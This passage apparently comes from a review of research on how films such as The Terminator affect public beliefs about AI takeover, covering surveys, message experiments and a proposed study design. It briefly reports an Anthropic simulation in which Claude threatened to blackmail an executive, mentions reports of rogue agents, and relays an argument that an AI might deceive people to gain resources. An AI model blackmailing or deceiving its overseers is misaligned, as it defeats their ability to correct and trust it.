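| Other habit | People who rarely or never watch science fiction | People who watch it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follow it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Hardly ever talk about new technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
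| Talk about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science fiction fans who followed technology news had become friendlier to AI, while fans who talked a lot about technology had become more hostile. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which mostly presented AI as progress, made friendly film robots seem plausible and menacing ones exaggerated. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because killer machines are more fun to talk about, but this is a guess, since nobody recorded the conversations.

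The table also makes the effects look bigger than they are for most people, because it compares people at the extremes. The average respondent watched science fiction and talked about technology a few times a month. Adding these combinations to the model, along with a third for news and conversation, raised the share of variation in support that it explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%.

In December 2022, members of the same research group surveyed 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports that frequent viewers of science fiction supported AI art more than people who seldom or never watched it, by 0.39 points on a scale from 0 to 4. They were also more inclined to think that the programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles, by 0.21 points. The researchers again controlled for demographics, politics,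 religion, total television viewing and how closely people followed technology news. People can like a technology and still expect it to do harm. In the whole sample, more people supported developing the programs than opposed it (36% against 20%), and 51% expected them to take jobs from artists.

Frequent viewers also gave answers further from the neutral middle of the scale. This is roughly what we'd expect if science fiction attracts some people to AI and frightens others. But people who followed technology news gave less neutral answers too, so an interest in technology might explain both results.

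The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young studied whether people who watch more science fiction think differently about autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. They describe the study in Good Authority, where academics explain their research. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a long list of hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. They found that only the most devoted fans, who had seen many of them, were more likely to oppose the trend towards such weapons. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill.

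### Why fans may differ to begin with

Science fiction fans differ from other people in ways that also affect their views of AI. In the 2020 panel, women supported AI about 0.2 points less than otherwise similar men. If men also watch more science fiction, a simple comparison of fans with other people would make the genre appear to increase support even if it had no effect. The researchers therefore controlled for sex, age and other characteristics.

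But they could only control for what they had measured. A love of machines since childhood may lead someone both to watch *Star Trek* and to welcome AI, while someone who finds killer robots upsetting may avoid both the films and the technology. Surveying people twice helps, because it allows a comparison between fans and non-fans who started out equally supportive. A love of machines could also affect how people's views change over the following six months, though.

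Most of these surveys asked about current viewing, which is a bigger problem for the question of AI takeover. Ruth, the invented nurse, saw *The Terminator* as a teenager. If she no longer watches science fiction, Brewer and colleagues would count her as a non-viewer, along with people who have never seen a film about AI. A fan who watches only space battles would count as a frequent viewer. Young and Carpenter's list of titles is a better measure of what people have ever seen.

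Even with a perfect list, a survey couldn't detect an influence that has reached everyone. People who have never seen *The Terminator* still hear the jokes and see the pictures. If the film has given the whole country the idea of machines taking over, it will seem to have had no effect when viewers are compared with non-viewers. Surveys of viewers can only show whether watching more makes a difference to people who already live in a culture full of these stories.

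### Skynet beside a warning

An experiment randomly assigns what people see, so every group has roughly the same share of fans. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that was part of the March 2020 survey and involved the same 1,936 adults as the panel.

All participants read the definition of AI from Monmouth's 2015 poll. About a quarter read nothing else. Another quarter also read that some people say AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A third group instead read that some people say AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". The rest read both statements.

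The researchers also varied the pictures. Some participants saw none, some saw Amazon's Alexa device and the logo of Apple's Siri, and some saw two harmless-looking personal robots. The rest saw a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the murderous AI of a 2015 *Avengers* film. The four texts and four picture conditions made 16 groups. Everyone then answered the three questions about support for AI.

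The text made a small difference. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful statement, 2.50 with no statement and 2.41 after the warning. Only the gap between the hopeful statement and the warning was statistically significant. The pictures, including those of Skynet and Ultron, made no significant difference by themselves.

The combination of text and picture did matter. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful statement beside Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the warning beside Skynet and Ultron. By a rough calculation, support was a quarter of a point lower in that last group than among people who read the same warning beside other pictures or none. One of the 16 groups had to come last even if the combination made no difference, but the test for combined effects had a *p*-value of 0.01, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce differences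 this large. The effect was still small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in answers.

Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known how to interpret the pictures unless the accompanying text made their meaning clear. A picture of the Terminator could be a joke or decoration when it appears beside a neutral definition, but it clearly illustrates the danger when it appears beside a sentence about the end of humanity.

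Support was lower in the group that saw the pictures than in the other groups that read the warning. If films mostly led people to dismiss the danger, the pictures should have made the warning less persuasive and left support higher. This is the most direct evidence available on how a reminder of the films affects a warning, and it suggests that the reminder doesn't weaken it.

But the experiment tested only a one-sentence warning attributed to "some", so it can't show whether a picture of the Terminator would damage the credibility of a named expert with a detailed argument. Seeing a metal skull might also have made people dislike AI more without making them think extinction was any more likely. The researchers measured support within moments of showing the pictures, so they couldn't tell whether the effect lasted.

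The AI art survey also supports this. Brewer and colleagues showed some participants a real tweet in which an artist said he was "extremely concerned" about a new image generator. On average, the tweet lowered support for AI art by about a quarter of a point. The drop was significantly larger among people who watched more science fiction, even though they generally liked AI art more than others did. But losing work to a machine is a much more ordinary danger than extinction, and people can find it believable without having seen *The Terminator*.

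### The words "killer robots"

Some critics accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons, of using the language of films to frighten the public. Carpenter tested the accusation soon after the campaign's launch and reported the results on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 US citizens, half answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and half answered the same question about "killer robots". In another pair of questions, one used dry military language and the other referred to "lethal robots".

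The wording made almost no difference. Most Americans opposed the weapons with either wording, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed. A reader of the blog objected that the real danger was the reverse, that a comic-book phrase would make a serious subject look silly. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little effect either way. But with 500 people in each half, she could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points.

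In their later study, Young and Carpenter also tested whether thinking about films changes people's answers. Half the sample went through the list of films and series before answering questions about autonomous weapons, and the other half did so afterwards. According to Good Authority, the order had no significant effect on the public as a whole, but the most devoted fans opposed the weapons more strongly when the films came first. Results for a small subgroup are more likely to be flukes, but here too there is no sign that reminding people of killer robots makes them take the danger less seriously.

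Autonomous weapons are easier to worry about than AI takeover, because armed drones already exist and a listener can fear such weapons without believing that a machine might develop goals of its own. People may also have already opposed the weapons so strongly that a frightening name could do little to increase their opposition.

Film images sometimes enter political arguments. Nader and colleagues recount that the robotic dogs the New York police acquired in 2020 reminded many residents of "Metalhead", a *Black Mirror* episode in which similar machines hunt people. City council members mentioned the resemblance when they attacked the decision to acquire the dogs, and the police cancelled the contract in April 2021. The episode may have made people more afraid of the dogs, or people may have objected to police robots anyway and found in *Black Mirror* a quick way to say why, as Theusch may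 have done with *The Terminator*.

### Watching a whole film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed a complete film to each of 56 people, most of them women in their early twenties who were taking social science classes. About half watched *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him. The others watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about a man who says he can travel through time. The two groups were equally absorbed in their films. They answered questions about care robots immediately afterwards and again about 16 days later.

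*Robot & Frank* gave its viewers a much clearer idea of what a care robot might do, such as which chores it could take on. On a five-point scale, they scored one point higher than the other group right after the film and 0.97 points higher two weeks later. But they were hardly more willing to use such a robot or get one for a relative. The difference was 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later, with standard errors of about 0.25, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

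Appel and colleagues emphasise their conclusion that the film increased acceptance indirectly. People with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that the robots fitted their own lives and principles, and people who felt this were more willing to use one. This conclusion is weaker than the result about clarity because only the film was assigned at random. People who already liked the idea of a care robot may simply have given positive answers throughout.

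The more useful result for AI takeover is that a single film gave people a concrete idea of an unfamiliar machine, and the idea lasted for two weeks. It did not clearly make them more willing to live with such a machine. *The Terminator* might similarly give people a vivid picture of a takeover while barely changing how likely they think it is. However, *Robot & Frank* is about a likeable machine in the near future, and Appel and colleagues warn that a film about a dangerous one could produce more negative attitudes.

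The film may also have benefited from being fairly realistic, since a robot butler is easier to fit into real life than an android from 2029. Appel and colleagues mention work by Rapp and others in which readers used information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less often than they used information from realistic ones.

### A story that changes what people think is right

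The strongest evidence that popular dystopias change people's views comes from research on a film that isn't about AI. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments with *The Hunger Games*, in which a girl becomes the symbol of a rebellion against a brutal government. Participants read an extract from the book and watched scenes from the film. They then rated various actions against a government that people see as unjust, from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable"). The control group gave its ratings without reading or watching any of this first.

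Across the three experiments, the story raised the average rating for armed rebellion from 20 to 27 and for violent protest from 21 to 27. Ratings for destroying property and for cyberattacks rose by similar amounts, but the rating for peaceful civil disobedience stayed at about 73. Most people still leaned against violence, but the story made them somewhat more tolerant of it, rather than more rebellious in general. It didn't reduce their trust in politicians, though critics of dystopian fiction might have expected it to.

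In Jones and Paris's first experiment, the story moved participants' average position on a slider by about eight points toward thinking that armed rebellion and similar acts could be justified. Jones and Paris overstate this result in The Critical Flame's *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, where they write that the story left participants "8 percentage points more likely" to think so. The average could shift that much if many people each moved the slider a little without anyone changing sides.

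Jones and Paris also ruled out some other explanations. In the second experiment, equally violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* car-chase films had no such effect, so excitement or violence alone can't explain the result. In the third, some participants read and watched news about real protests in Thailand in which police used tear gas and water cannon. The news had little effect, and participants who saw *The Hunger Games* rated violence as more justifiable than those who saw the news did. The fictional rebellion seems to have been more persuasive than the real protests, perhaps because the novelist could make the government as wicked and the heroine as sympathetic as the story required.

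The third experiment is less convincing than the first two. Participants who saw *The Hunger Games* rated armed rebellion only five points higher than the control group did, a gap that could be due to chance. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which make statistical significance easier to reach by testing for an effect only in the predicted direction. The combined result for armed rebellion would still be significant under a stricter test. But they measured responses right after the story, and they acknowledge that such lessons may not last and that people may not act on them.

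Their data also show the problem with comparing fans and non-fans. People who already knew *The Hunger Games* rated violent action about eight points higher than people who didn't, regardless of which group they were randomly assigned to. When Jones and Paris adjusted for age and sex, the gap shrank to six points, because younger people were more tolerant of violence and presumably more familiar with the story. The remaining gap could be an effect of the books and films, or people who were already more tolerant of violence may have liked them for that reason.

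Familiarity didn't noticeably weaken the extract's effect, although the estimate is imprecise. If the same is true of *The Terminator*, seeing it again could still change the views of people who know it well.

But it's hard to say which way it would move them. *The Hunger Games* changed a moral judgement, and Jones and Paris didn't ask whether its viewers thought such a government was any more likely to take power in America. Someone could conclude from a film about Skynet that people should never hand weapons to machines, and still think nobody will build a Skynet. For a communicator, a moral lesson like that might be more useful than raising someone's estimate of the risk by a few percentage points, since it bears directly on what people want governments and companies to do.

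### When everybody watches the same film

Small experiments can't reproduce what happens when a film becomes a national event. With a release on that scale, researchers can ask people the same questions before and after it, and viewers see the film in ordinary surroundings, with friends or family, and argue about it the next day. *The Day After*, about a nuclear war and its effects on Kansas and Missouri, reached a huge American television audience on one evening in November 1983. *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which climate change brings on a sudden ice age, filled cinemas around the world in 2004.

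This design can't separate the film's effect from the effects of other things people saw or read around the same time. The channel that showed *The Day After* followed it with a discussion in which the astronomer Carl Sagan debated nuclear weapons with former officials. If viewers were more worried the next morning, the cause could have been the film, the discussion or the newspapers. Researchers can ask the same questions of people who didn't watch and subtract any change in their answers. But people choose whether to watch a film about nuclear war, and those who do may have been ready to change their minds anyway. People who didn't watch will also hear about the film from others, which makes its own effect look smaller than it was.

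Results from either film would apply only partly to AI takeover. Americans in 1983 already knew that another country had thousands of nuclear missiles aimed at them, so *The Day After* only had to show what a nuclear attack would be like. A film about AI takeover has to persuade viewers that the danger could exist at all. That is harder, and most viewers don't expect a thriller to attempt it.

The closest equivalent for AI would be a large panel survey timed around the release of a popular film about a machine takeover. Researchers would need to ask people to estimate the probability of a takeover and say how much they like AI, then survey them again after a few weeks.

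### Old answers about a new technology

All of these studies collected their data before 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated any of them in 2025 or 2026. Only the survey about AI art was done after the release of ChatGPT, a few weeks later. In 2020, Bingaman and colleagues used pictures of a smart speaker and a phone assistant's logo to represent harmless real-world AI.

People may learn less about AI from films now. Appel and colleagues expected a film to clarify a technology less for viewers who already knew something about it, and people who talk to a chatbot every day no longer depend on films for their idea of what AI is like. But that experience doesn't include a takeover, so their idea of one may still come from films.

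If Brewer and colleagues are right, science fiction fans who followed technology news grew friendlier to AI in 2020 because the news was mostly positive. The reports of rogue agents in 2026 should then have made such fans less friendly to AI, by making Skynet seem less exaggerated.

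## Experiments that explain AI risk to the public

If films had already taught people why AI might take over, a short article about it should hardly change their answers. In most experiments, at least some people's answers do change, which suggests that they didn't hold their initial beliefs firmly. But participants may also change an answer because they have guessed what the researcher hopes to see, or keep it because the article didn't convince them.

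### News articles and videos

In her December 2022 pre-post study, Georgiadis asked ten groups of 50 people to list likely causes of extinction and give a percentage for AI. Each group then read or watched a different article or video and answered again.

The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. By Bayes' rule, a rise from 13.5% to 20.3% means treating the article or video as about 1.6 times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. So the articles and videos had some influence, but participants didn't treat them as strong evidence.

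The change in the lists is weaker evidence of a change in belief than the change in the percentages. Fewer than one participant in ten had named AI at first, so most of those who changed their list added something they had not thought of, or had left out, a few minutes earlier. Any article about AI and extinction would remind them of it. Georgiadis also counted only increases, so a participant who dropped AI from the list counted the same as one whose list stayed the same. The average percentage doesn't have this problem, because decreases offset increases.

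In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study with seven new items and 350 Americans. The share of participants who added AI to their lists or moved it up was highest after an item from The Economist, at 52%, and lowest after two from Fox News, at about 30%. The average estimate rose by 11 points after an article by Yudkowsky in Time, but by only about 4 after a Fox News article and another Time article that Barten had co-written. The Observatory also asked how concerned people were on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

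The Observatory suggests that people respond more to media they trust. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But Time published both the article that raised estimates most and one of the two that raised them least, so an article's content must matter too, unless the difference is due to chance. With only 50 people per item, even the gap between 52% and 30% has a margin of error of about 19 points.

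### An argument about music

Neither study had a control group, so we don't know how much the answers would have changed if people had read about something else. Informal polls that Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran in 2024 give some idea. In the main poll, described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 500 Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again.

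Estimates rose by only about 1.3 points on average. Of the participants, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. If the arguments had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants found it more compelling than all but two of the real arguments, and it did better at raising estimates than two of the real ones. This makes it hard to take small changes in such answers seriously.

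The same result is mildly reassuring about Georgiadis's study, though. Participants in both studies could easily guess what the researchers were interested in. If guessing were enough to raise estimates by seven points, it should have raised them by more than 1.3 points here. Still, someone who has just watched a news report may feel more pressure to react than someone who has read a paragraph.

Grace and Young's first, much smaller poll listed counterarguments under each argument. After reading them, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. People seem to have responded to whichever side they had just read, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that films had already fixed their views.

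The most successful arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or change happening too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents, including one that compares AI to a second intelligent species, did less well, although they most resemble science fiction films. People may have thought of hostile machines as fiction, or they may have already known the idea, so the argument added little. With only about 45 people per argument, the ranking could also be due to chance.

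Results can look quite different with a comparison group. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 815 Americans answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. Most read neutral explanations of language models or of the systems that recommend products and videos, but 97 read a "Doomsday" packet. It combined a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and an Anthropic report on a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

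After reading the Doomsday packet, people rated AI's effect on society 0.4 points less positively on a five-point scale and lost some confidence in safety testing. But their agreement with statements about humans losing control of AI fell slightly, by 0.14 points, a result Hou and colleagues call inconclusive.

However, the researchers used different statements before and after the reading, and the later ones were more extreme. Before reading, for example, people judged whether AI can influence opinions, and afterwards whether humans might become unable to turn it off. Among people who read the neutral texts about language models, agreement fell by 0.29 points in one group and 0.41 in another. The Doomsday readers ended up about 0.2 points more worried about losing control than the neutral readers. Without the neutral groups for comparison, a researcher could have concluded that the Doomsday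 packet had no effect.

### Newcomers at a book talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the best evidence on how people's earlier knowledge affects their reactions. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

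Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%. This overstates the change, because 61% chose the same range both times. The average rose by about 6 points, similar to the rise in Georgiadis's study.

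| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more. People who already knew the arguments probably changed their estimates less because they heard little that was new. Most of the newcomers must have known *The Terminator* or something like it, so their larger change suggests that knowing the film is not as good as knowing the arguments.

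These results call for caution because there were only 15 newcomers, and the apparent reversal among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have felt that they had known very little. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soares was testing the effect of his own talk, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous.

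### Fear, hope and other harms

Experiments with a control group also find that short texts can make people see more risk. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, surveyed 1,200 Americans, randomly assigning them to a control group or to read one of three articles about how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One article was fearful, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

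The fearful article raised readers' sense of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. But readers also found it less credible than the other articles. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful one, though the differences between the articles could be due to chance.

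Barten pointed out in a comment that something else about the articles could have caused the differences, since there was only one article per emotion. Johanna also asks readers to interpret the results with caution, because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The comparison with the control group is more convincing than her explanations involving fear, hope and credibility, because she randomly assigned which article people read but not how they reacted to it.

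Critics of talk about extinction often worry that it distracts people from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The control group saw none.

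Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, participants who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It disappeared in the third and largest experiment. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

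Five headlines changed participants' ratings, even though the participants had spent decades around films about murderous machines. But the change was small, and the question was ambiguous. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone could give a higher rating without thinking that a catastrophe was any more likely.

A message can also make people more worried without being the one they find most compelling. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest. The study measured which messages people prefer, not which ones change their minds. Someone might choose a message about jobs because they already agree with it, but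 learn more from one about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that films like *The Terminator* help audiences imagine a loss of control but can lead them to group it with superhero villains. That is plausible, but their test of themes doesn't show whether it is true.

Some outreach relies on the authority of the people giving the warning, and the evidence for this approach is mixed. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the first round of messages told people to worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei were worried. This persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives, so Engagious rewrote the script around the Hugging Face incident for the second round. Participants had supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. In Grace and Young's poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader of AI Impacts suggested that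 many participants may have found it comforting, because it gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates and participants had started with an average of 24%.

### A machine that decides and a machine that feels

The argument for expecting an AI takeover doesn't depend on sentience, although Skynet in the Terminator films attacks after it becomes self-aware. If people feared only machines with feelings, it would be hard to convince them that an AI without feelings could be dangerous.

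*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* describes four experiments on whether feelings or independence make an AI seem more dangerous. The 2,702 American participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion switches itself on when a breeze cools the room and decides to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, it feels intense pleasure at the breeze. Participants then rated statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people".

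| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on expected harm | Effect of sentience on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Higher, by about 0.5 points out of 7 | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Higher, by about 0.5 points out of 7 |
| 3 | 741 | Higher | No clear effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | Slightly higher | No clear effect |

Describing Corion as autonomous made people expect more harm in every experiment, though in the largest one the effect was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Describing it as sentient did so only in the second experiment, which didn't mention whether Corion was autonomous. People who read that it had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher out of 100 than people who read that it had none. When the later experiments described its autonomy explicitly, adding feelings no longer made a clear difference to how much harm people expected. The paper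 suggests that sentience frightens people partly because they assume it includes autonomy.

This helps communicators who would rather not talk about consciousness, because they can instead describe a system that acts on its own and sets its own goals. But Corion does nothing threatening, and people rated the harm from AI in general, not the probability of a takeover. Autonomy also had no effect on support for banning advanced AI.

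Few people seem to dismiss the danger because machines lack feelings. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at people's reasons for rejecting a 2023 Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 5% said AI couldn't do harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous, and only some of them will have had sentience in mind. About 9% said AI would stay under human control. Explaining instrumental goals answers that objection more directly.

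Communicators probably don't need to avoid every word that makes AI sound human. In their main experiment, Hou and colleagues compared texts that described how language models "think and make the decisions they do" with texts that referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on most of the participants' answers. But a single reading can't show how years of such language might affect people.

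An explanation can also describe the danger without mentioning robots. Wilson had people spend three minutes reading an article based on an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In the analogy, a child who has inherited a company must hire an adult to run it and can't easily tell honest candidates from schemers. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. This was a pilot study, and it's hard to know how many would have reported more concern after reading any article on the subject.

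### The test that is missing

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only whether a warning about AI takeover mentions a film. Bingaman and colleagues came close when they put pictures of Skynet and Ultron beside a warning, but they measured support for AI. Good Authority and Duck of Minerva describe studies on reminders of films and the phrase "killer robots", but those studies were about autonomous weapons. The message experiments don't report whether people who had seen the films changed their answers less than people who hadn't.

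A fairly simple experiment could fill the gap, with participants randomly assigned to four groups.

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| 1 | An article on an unrelated subject |
| 2 | A one-page explanation of why an AI system might seek power, with a neutral opening sentence |
| 3 | The same page, with an opening sentence saying that the danger resembles *The Terminator* |
| 4 | The same page, with an opening sentence saying that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* |

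Comparing the first two groups would show whether the explanation works, and comparing the third and fourth with the second would show whether the film helps or hurts. The three opening sentences should be about the same length, and none should contain a new argument.

A week before the experiment, participants would answer a longer survey on many subjects, including how likely they think AI takeover is and which films they have seen. The gap and the other questions would make the purpose harder to guess and keep the films from being fresh in their minds. After the reading, they would type in one probability for AI takeover and another for extinction by AI. A text box is better than a set of ranges, because Grace and Young got much lower answers when people chose from buttons. Participants would also say how far they trusted the writer and rank AI against other problems, and they could request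 more information. The researchers should ask the main questions again a month later, since none of the message experiments reports whether its effects lasted.

The experiment should also ask people to describe in their own words how a takeover would happen, because what people picture can differ from what they expect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Hungary and asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI, and separately what they really expected. About a third used a film as shorthand for the bad future, as in "Like the Matrix!". These students usually didn't expect the film to come true, but thought that milder versions of its problems might be real. Mentioning *The Terminator* could likewise lead more people to describe robots without changing how likely they think a takeover is.

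The number of participants depends on how small an effect is worth finding. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\times(1.96+0.84)^2\times\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers. Percentages for extinction vary a lot, so 25 points is a reasonable guess for σ. A difference of 3 points, a little under half of the increase in Georgiadis's study, would be large enough to matter to a communicator. That gives

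$$n \approx \frac{2\times 7.84\times 625}{9}\approx 1{,}090$$

or roughly 4,400 people in four groups. The researchers would need to recruit about 5,500 if a fifth of them dropped out before the last survey. That is realistic, since Hoes and Gilardi had 4,800 in their third experiment alone. Adjusting for each person's earlier estimate would make the results more precise, and would roughly halve the number needed if the two estimates had a correlation of 0.7.

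Testing whether the mention affects people who have seen *The Terminator* differently from people who haven't would take about four times as many participants, if that difference were as large as the mention's overall effect.

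## What to say when someone brings up The Terminator

On a podcast in March 2021, Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked Kelsey Piper whether the threat was "for real". She answered that AI risk didn't look much like the film. skluug wrote an essay arguing that the honest answer was yes. Other communicators would rather talk about jobs and children, or want better stories to replace the film. Nobody appears to have tested these answers against each other, so choosing between them takes judgement.

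### Saying yes

skluug's own answer to Yglesias would have been "Yes. That is for real." The time travel isn't, skluug would have added, but the part about AI is, and hardly anyone is trying to prevent it. Both steps of the two-step argument are in the film, so a listener who mentions it has already understood something. Telling such people that they have the wrong idea makes them feel "stupid, uncertain, and alienated". It can also backfire. If a speaker denies the resemblance and then describes machines wiping out humanity, the audience will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something.

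Yglesias wrote a sample conversation for Slow Boring in which a stranger asks an AI safety researcher whether the job is about something like the Terminator. "Basically!" the researcher replies, then explains that the worry is about a system like Skynet, which people built to defend the country and which decided that people were the threat. The researcher adds that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns. When the stranger says this sounds weird, the researcher agrees and recommends Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Yglesias admits he only skimmed the book, which lends some support to his case for the films, since far more people will watch one than read Bostrom.

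Yglesias also thinks the films handle politics well. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the disaster by destroying the research behind Skynet, but in the third film we learn that she only delayed it. He finds this realistic because competing militaries won't stop developing AI after one act of sabotage. He concludes that somebody has to work out how to build a safe system. A supporter of an international treaty could use the same story to argue that no country can stop the race alone.

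One of his arguments is weak. He points out that the films annoy AI researchers who see no danger, and takes this as a sign that worried researchers should embrace them. But the unworried researchers may be annoyed because the films spread a false idea, which would be a reason for everyone to avoid them.

The main problem with saying yes is that the speaker and the listener may have different parts of the film in mind. Yglesias acknowledges this, writing that people will understandably take him for an idiot if they think he is warning them about a strong android in a leather jacket. The films can also suggest the wrong remedy, because their heroes survive by winning fights. A listener might conclude that we can wait until the machines attack, or that AI is safe as long as nobody gives it a body.

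Yglesias's researcher deals with this by agreeing with the picture and immediately correcting it. That takes only a few seconds, but we don't know whether listeners remember the correction as well as they remember the android.

### Saying no

Piper told Yglesias that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people who picture killer robots naturally find the subject ridiculous. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Harris and Yudkowsky likewise rejected the idea of machines that turn malicious for no reason. Dylan Matthews wrote in a headline that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than *The Terminator*.

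The worry about looking silly is reasonable. Even the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a book on existential risk, admitted in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* that he has a little trouble taking supervolcanoes seriously. He accepts the science, but the name sounds to him "a bit comic book". If a name can have that effect on Ord, a Schwarzenegger film could have a stronger effect on someone who has never thought about AI takeover.

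The other worry is that films suggest the wrong cause of the danger. A listener who thinks it comes from hatred will relax on hearing that machines don't hate anyone. Yudkowsky explained to Harris how a machine could deceive people without malice. A conman lies because he wants money, even if he doesn't enjoy lying. An AI with almost any goal could likewise work out that people will give it more resources if they think it is nice. Harris warned that people tend to regard this as "pure anthropomorphism and delusion" when they first hear it, so a communicator has to explain why deception doesn't require malice, whichever answer they give about the film.

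skluug suspects that many denials have a simpler motive. People think the plot of *The Terminator* is silly, advocates don't want AI risk to seem silly, and so they say the two are different. skluug calls this "fundamentally dishonest". That is too harsh, because two things can be alike in some ways and different in others, and Harris and Yudkowsky were sincerely objecting to the idea of malice. But the denials often get the film wrong, since Skynet attacks people because they threaten it. Matthews's main evidence was a pair of scenarios by Paul Christiano, who replied that the second one "really is more like Terminator".

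Denying that AI risk resembles The Terminator doesn't make it sound much less strange. skluug points out that people find the plot silly largely because a machine tries to exterminate humanity, and a warning about extinction has to include that part. skluug recommends admitting with good humour that the warning sounds crazy, and then standing by it.

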